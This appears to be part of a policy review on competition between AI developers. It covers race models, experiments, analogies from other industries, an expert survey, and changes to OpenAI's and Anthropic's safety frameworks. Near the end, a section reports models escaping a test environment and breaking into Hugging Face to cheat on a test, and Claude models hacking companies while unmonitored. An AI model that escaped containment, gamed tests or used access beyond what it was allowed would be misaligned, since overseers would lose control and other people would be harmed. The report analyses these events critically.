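The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected payoff to the firm that achieves AGI changes from positive to negative. Firms still race in these larger markets. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), published by the school where two of the authors work, that firms race "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

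A firm can prefer that nobody builds AGI and still gain by building it first. In an example with invented numbers, a firm values winning with a safe AGI at 100, doom at −150, and any other outcome at 0. Whoever builds AGI first has a 50% chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth −25 on average, which is worse for the firm than nobody building AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm faces the same risk of doom with no chance of gaining the 100, which is worth −75 on average. The firm is therefore 50 better off winning than letting a rival win.

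Competitive pressure could explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build advanced AI first. It also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone lets each firm stop sacrificing safety to keep up.

The effect of giving every firm more resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. AGI arrives sooner in both cases. Below the critical size, firms also put more resources into safety and the risk of doom falls, but above it the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few developers were left. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough for both safety and new capabilities. This would also concentrate power, which is the other danger in the argument about unilateral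 decisions.

### The prize and the shared risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asked how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule that binds them all. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

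The danger in any month rises with how capable AI models are and how fast their capability is growing, and falls as developers learn more about safety. Slowing down therefore means that developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but also spend more months exposed to the dangers of that level.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

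He then worked out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts it. V is the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. Total hazard H is the danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change. They lose only by getting their profits later, at the discount rate r, so they accept another month whenever V is at least r.

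A developer deciding alone counts the danger differently. If there are N developers, each bears only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds, and this is all it weighs against the delay. The remainder is the hazard externality, the part of the added risk that falls on others. The developer also loses some of its chance of winning if it waits a month, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

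V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% that would be enough under a common rule.

| What developers take into account | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
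|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize, and one third of the hazard they add | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and one third of the hazard they add | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months are calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) A research share of 0.06% can still amount to a lot of research, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months a developer has almost 3,000 times the computing power it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than three times what a racing developer used for research on its first day.

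Neither the prize nor the hazard externality fully explains the race by itself. Removing the prize for speed first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%, but removing it when developers already count all the hazard they add closes only 39% of that gap. The two forces multiply because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to everything it gains from speed. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the prize.

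Adding developers also speeds up the race in Gan's model. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five, because each then puts everything except its safety share into capability research. Each newcomer in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed pool, so the race speeds up under either assumption.

These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and calculated the 69 months and the 6% they are compared with. He assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then set κ so that they would choose to do so. The prize matters so much in the model partly because of that step, since discounting and the hazard externality were not enough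 to explain such a high share and the prize had to account for the rest.

Some results hold even when the inputs change a lot. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at racing speed, a common rule stretches it to 84, and the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 4%. If the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, but the prize explains only 44% of the gap on average. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the 50% share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median probability of catastrophe is 5 to 10%. The surveys asked about AI in general, not about a takeoff at full speed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but many researchers may well put the danger below the range where his calibration works.

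The common rule in the table would also be the most profitable rule for the developers as a group. It doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, or for what customers would lose by waiting years longer for better AI.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed achieves much less in this model. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the racing developers would use the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits, will not slow the race. Publishing all research findings immediately would slow developers as much as a common rule on speed.

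### What happens when one developer slows down

If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its research share to the coordinated 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. The rivals' reaction accounts for only about four points of this fall, since by calculation from Gan's figures the chance would have dropped to about 61% without it.

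When one developer slows down, its rivals may not. They become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with fewer serious contenders, a month's lead over the remaining rivals can matter more, which encourages them to hurry. In a race between N developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each developer keeps whoever wins. For three developers, that threshold is three times. The prize in Gan's baseline is worth exactly that much, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown and slow down only in response to a large one.

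UChicago Harris draws a more hopeful conclusion from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors "should respond by slowing down as well", and all may end up better off. In that model, a firm that holds back shifts resources from speed to safety, so its rivals face a slower and safer competitor. In Gan's model, the developer only slows down, because its spending on safety is fixed.

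The two accounts agree that rivals may slow down, but differ on how far one can rely on it. Gan's result shows that rivals can slow down too little to matter much, and his figures for milder restraint are similar. A developer that alone cuts its research share to 10% achieves 30% of what a common rule at 10% would. The word "convincingly" also matters a lot, because in Gan's model a promise by all three developers to keep to the coordinated speed would not hold without enforcement. Each would gain by speeding up again.

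### When racing stops

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when two countries would both choose not to accelerate. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from the added danger.

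A country whose rival keeps to the normal pace gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 12. If c is 5, both accelerate and receive 65 each, instead of the 70 each would receive if neither accelerated.

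If c is 20 instead, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, so when both are at the normal pace, neither has a reason to leave it. But both accelerating is also stable. Once a rival accelerates, the danger exists either way, so a country that holds back only reduces its own chance of being first. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each country will do what it expects the other to do, so a reliable way of checking on the rival may be enough to keep both at the normal pace, which it would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

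The study then lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. They can agree to hold back for as long as both do so, and to accelerate for good if either breaks the agreement. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the benefits of many peaceful rounds can outweigh the gain from cheating. As its arrival becomes more likely, those future benefits shrink and cheating becomes more tempting. By this reasoning, countries that want to agree on restraint should do so early.

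*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. In its basic game, mutual cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game made the rivalry less stable, as did allowing pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added catastrophic risks that accumulate over time.

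Companies can also change speed over time and see each other do so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms. Each can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1, while knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what is known to be safe, but beyond that point a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing together no faster than safety knowledge does.

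A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms' profits grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace, where g is less than 1. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth but exposes them to a hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes. When λ is lower than the extra growth, pacing cannot last, because either firm would earn more by racing even if its rival immediately joined in.

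A second, higher threshold is (1 − g)α, the extra growth a firm gets by racing against a rival that never slows down. If the hazard exceeds this, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival races on, so a race by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria, as in RAND's coordination game. In one example in this range, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down first. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing.

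With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger holds the firms back. Faster safety research therefore protects the firms directly and reduces what they gain by racing. Firms that care more about the distant future also find it easier to pace. But if capabilities are already far beyond what is safe, safety would take so long to catch up that a leader prefers to keep racing.

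Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to pace themselves.

In this model, contrary to *Racing to the Precipice*, information about a rival's progress helps prevent a race. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases an AI model, it can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, so between the two thresholds, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower threshold, even complete openness about progress would not stop the race. The two papers reach different results because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only increase the pressure to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response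 deters cheating.

However, even great danger may not stop firms from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms competing for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning control that rivals cannot later challenge. It identifies a "suicide region" in which fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't stop firms from deploying AGI as quickly as possible, even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper finds that well-designed legal liability could restrain them by holding developers responsible for unsafe deployment. It also finds that monitoring rivals' research slows the race early on but makes the final stage less stable.

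### The assumptions behind the results

All of these models assume some trade-off between safety and speed. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only k units, the team with the highest c − ks would win, and the same derivation would give s = µ/(ken) when nobody's capability is known. For five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, and at k = 0.4 the risk disappears. If customers preferred safer AI systems so strongly that precautions helped a developer to win, competition would raise safety.

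The most important number is therefore how much safety work delays a frontier developer, and none of these papers measures it. The delay surely differs between kinds of work. Weeks of testing before a release can delay it by weeks, while making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it sell better. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions could change if speed did not increase risk. They add that a hasty developer might cause small accidents, provoke a public backlash and lose its lead.

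In Gan's model, by contrast, delay helps because researchers use the extra months to learn how to make AI safer. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so a racing developer would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much safety researchers can learn during it.

The models also assume that coming first brings an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can delay the deployment of AI as well as rush it. When being first brings a large advantage, firms deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar. But firms may also wait for a rival to try a risky product first so that they can learn from the result. A developer that can copy a leader's discoveries within months has less reason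 to hurry than the winner-take-all models assume.

Most of the models also assume that competitors agree on how dangerous the race is. Developers disagree about this, and the RAND game shows how much harm that could do. Suppose one country believes that c is 20 and the other believes it is 5. The optimistic country accelerates whatever its rival does. The worried country would have preferred restraint, but its best reply to an accelerating rival is to accelerate too. As with the unilateralist's curse, the country with the lowest estimate of the danger determines the outcome for both, and here it also leads the more cautious country to race.

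## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

In the race models, competitors are assumed to give up safety when doing so helps them win. Nobody can run a controlled trial on frontier developers, so the closest tests of that assumption are studies of paid volunteers, scientists racing to publish, and industries such as vehicle inspection. Competition made people hurry or lower their standards in most of these cases. The effect ranged from slight to large, and it did the most damage where the shortcut harmed someone other than the person taking it.

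### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

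Unsafe moves also earned more points during the race. Two Safe moves earned each player 1 point and two Unsafe moves earned each 2 points. If the moves differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. But Unsafe moves exposed winners, and only winners, to the risk of a setback at the end, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

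The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to affect how often those players chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe moves after round 1 | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe |
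|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the rules, for a race of average length. The effect may be missing partly because a single Unsafe move can be enough to win. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move wins the prize, and even at the 90% setting that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

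Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, after players had not behaved as their original model predicted. Players chose Unsafe more often in it than in the 60% version, but the comparison is weak because the two versions ran in different months and 67 of the 97 players in the 10% version were South African, against 24 of 105 in the 60% version. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. As the table shows, two players who always chose Unsafe in the 10% version did slightly better than two who always chose Safe, so players had little reason to choose Safe.

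The paper takes its title from the findings of exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after their hypotheses had failed. The clearest finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient is about 0.6, so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. In another model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than replies to the last move.

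The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, compared with 0.11 in the other). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it later, though this result also loses significance in the fullest analysis. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, give the idea more support, since participants often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low.

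They also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies, such as always playing Unsafe or copying the rival's last move. The model reproduced the overall pattern, but it fitted the data best when success had little influence on which strategy players adopted and much of their behaviour was random.

All the players had a rival and competed for the same prize. Because none worked alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. It does suggest that competitors match each other's restraint as well as their haste.

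An Unsafe move in the game also put only the player's own winnings at risk, so there was no hazard externality. A game between two strangers for £2 can't show whether companies would be more reckless or more careful than the players. Companies might be more reckless because they bear less of the harm, or more careful because they have regulators, courts and a reputation to think about.

### Scientists who fear being scooped

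Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which also records objective measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures for about 20,000 structures to check whether scientists do worse work when they are in a hurry.

They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from. They then compared promising projects (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Promising projects had almost a 10% chance of ending up in a race between teams, compared with 6% for unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

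Adjusting for the size of the protein, a fair guide to how hard it is to work on, shrank the quality gap by only a tenth, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as projects became more promising. The difference between the two kinds of team, the best estimate of competition's effect, was 0.4 standard deviations in quality and more than four months in time.

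Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not measurably worse, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that whether a race actually happened is a poor measure of that fear.

Researchers surveyed 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly doing the same work, and the rest that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. Either competition mostly removes delay that does little for quality, or scientists are reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks. A larger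 survey found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered, though only about one in twelve of the researchers contacted completed it.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scientists who publish a result first get more attention, but that teams beaten to it are only 2.6% less likely to publish. Rivals may therefore rush for much smaller rewards than the winner-take-all prize that race models usually assume.

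Other teams later solve the same proteins again, and the best of their versions close about three quarters of the quality gap between the rushed structures and what unhurried teams would have produced. But improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Repeating the work is also a remedy only when a poor first attempt does no lasting damage.

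### Inspectors who compete for drivers

Many governments license private garages to test vehicles. The driver chooses the garage and usually wants a pass, but other people breathe the exhaust when a garage passes a car that should have failed. A garage that tests honestly may lose customers to a lenient one.

In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (2026), Barahona, Montero and Skorin studied more than 15 million inspections of older cars in Chile. The government decides when a new inspection station may open, so the researchers could compare the same stations and the same cars before and after a rival arrived. Existing stations became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass a car. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20%. Pass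 rates began to rise at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to be known for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

Each station would have been better off if every station had tested honestly, because they shared a fixed number of drivers and a station caught cheating could lose its licence. But like the firms in the race models, they failed to coordinate.

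Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. That may explain why *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found only a tiny effect in 28 million emissions tests in New York, which already had more than 11,000 stations, so few drivers depended on a single one. One more station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is enough to let through about one in every 100 cars that should fail.

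The New York data help to show that competition was the cause. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company, and have no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations. New stations, which had few regular customers yet, were more lenient under competition than established ones.

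Sweden designed its vehicle inspection market to discourage leniency and regulates it heavily. Even so, *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) analysed 22.5 million tests from 2010 to 2015 and found that inspectors were more lenient where competition was stronger. Car makers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a modelling study that linked fierce competition between manufacturers to more cheating on emissions.

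If AI developers behaved like Chilean inspection stations, reducing their number from five to four would achieve little, because most of the harm comes from having even one competitor. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single station chosen by public tender, so that firms compete for the contract rather than for drivers. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be under such monopolies. This remedy suits a standard service with a fixed price and a provider the government can replace. It would be much harder to apply to frontier AI, where the monopolist might know far more than the government about its product and might be difficult to replace.

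### When competition does not harm safety

Chilean stations test brakes and other safety equipment as well as emissions. After a rival arrived they became about as lenient on safety as on emissions. Yet Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers still learn about a fault when the station passes the car, and then repair it later or drive more carefully until they do. A driver with bad brakes is in danger, whereas a driver with a dirty exhaust mostly harms other people. (Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect would be hard to detect.)

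Competition can raise quality when customers notice and want it. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets facing more competition kept more goods in stock, although other studies found the opposite among factories and retailers. In their own study, garages also competed to please customers, but those customers wanted their cars to pass the test.

Penalties could in principle make a firm take account of the harm it does to others, but they work poorly if nobody can tell which firm is cutting corners. Chile already inspects its vehicle-testing stations intensively, but when they all pass too many cars, no station's pass rate stands out. Drivers have no reason to complain about passing, and people with damaged lungs cannot trace the damage to a particular station. Liability should be more effective where a failure is obvious and the victim knows whom to sue.

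Customers notice when an AI model gives wrong answers or deletes their files, and they can switch to a competitor, so competition should push developers to fix such faults. Few customers would notice if a developer spent an extra month testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that testing would mostly benefit people who never bought the product. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable for its users while weakening the precautions that protect everyone else. A developer's record on reliability is weak evidence that it takes those precautions.

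### What AI experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Each expert estimated the severity only of risks they knew about.

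One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", the risk that an AI race between companies or states leads to the release of unsafe systems. The experts rated its expected severity at 3.49 out of 5, at the top of the list and level with "dangerous AI capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so the estimate includes events far short of human extinction.

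These are opinions, not measurements of how much competition lowers safety. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and people who choose that work are probably more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. The categories also overlap, since a race that led to a dangerous model could count under competition or dangerous capabilities. When all the experts chose their three most concerning risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

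The experts thought competition was one of the easier risks to reduce. They expected "pragmatic" measures by companies and governments to cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics to about 7%. They expected the same effort to cut the chance of one from concentrated power only from 18% to 11%. The survey did not specify the measures, so each expert may have had a different policy in mind.

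## What AI companies have done when rivals were close

OpenAI and Anthropic have had close rivals for years, so nobody can observe how careful either would be without competition. Researchers in Chile could compare the same inspection stations before and after a competitor arrived, but no such comparison exists for frontier AI. The evidence is what the companies promised, what they did, and how they and their staff explained it.

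Companies have a stake in those explanations. A company may prefer to blame its rivals rather than its investors when it wants to drop a costly promise, and to call a precaution it left out a misjudgement rather than a shortcut.

### Testing and monitoring at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests before a release from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a later model. Eight people familiar with the tests said the testing had become less thorough, and the newspaper linked this to pressure on OpenAI to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

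OpenAI's safety framework set no minimum length for testing, so shorter tests did not violate it. The company's explanation is also plausible up to a point, since a developer that has already built its tests can run them faster on the next model. But automation does little to reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

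The timing fits the claim about competition, because OpenAI had more close rivals in 2025 than in early 2023. But demand for its products had also grown, which could have led it to hurry even without rivals.

A more serious lapse came to light in July 2026. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" at the time. Testers can have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, which may hide how much it can do, but other measures then have to contain it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the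 company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It has since extended the monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A developer in a hurry would therefore have had a reason to skip it where the danger seemed low. But OpenAI describes a misjudgement and does not mention rivals as a cause.

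Anthropic made the same omission. Gioino reports that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Competition could lead close rivals to neglect the same precaution, but the two companies may also have shared a mistaken idea of what a model under test could do, like the correlated errors in the model of the unilateralist's curse. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not say which ones.

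The Financial Times also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial, which said that the team still existed and that the leaders for each kind of risk reported to the company's head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. This is evidence of a reorganisation, but it is unclear whether OpenAI now does less safety work.

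According to the original report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. That suggests pressure from investors, which is hard to separate from pressure from rivals. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and had to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. A company without competitors would also have to satisfy its shareholders, though it could probably take longer to do so.

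### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Some companies take competition into account in their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities but without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

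OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, left the Preparedness Framework in place in 2026. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so this clause may change.

Other developers made similar exceptions. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

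These clauses make some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent fewer attacks if criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. A rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape from a test environment, and the danger is greater if both models might escape.

The promise to stay stricter than the rival does not prevent a general decline in safeguards either. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and three developers scored 9, 8 and 3. The first two could drop to just above 3 and still be stricter than the third, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it meets that condition. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders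 can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards required as models became more capable, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, version 3 dropped the commitment to pause, and Anthropic has since updated the policy several times (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

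Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It said that if other developers carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and a company that had paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

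The company also gave other reasons. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not passed the rules that Anthropic hoped its policy would encourage. A single company might also be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it requires regular public reports on risk.

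*Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that a team can be careful without risking its lead if it is far ahead, but not if a rival is just behind it. When several developers are close together, though, each can reasonably deny that it is leading, so the promise may never take effect.

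In Gan's race model, if one developer slows down sharply, the chance of catastrophe falls even though the others keep racing. This gives some reason to think that pausing alone could help. But the model assumes that all developers are equally careful. If the most careful developer slows down, a less careful one is more likely to win, which would reduce the benefit and might cancel it.

This is the clearest case here of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic named its competitors as a reason. It is less clear that Anthropic's conduct changed. Showing that would require finding a model that it trained under the new policy but would have had to stop training under the old one.

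Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

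Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter dated 26 November 2026, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that safety policies had already given way "in the name of competitive pressures". One of his examples was the removal of the commitment to pause. But he also credited Anthropic with delaying its next frontier pre-training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. So Anthropic slowed down later in the year, although its policy no longer required it to pause.

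### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

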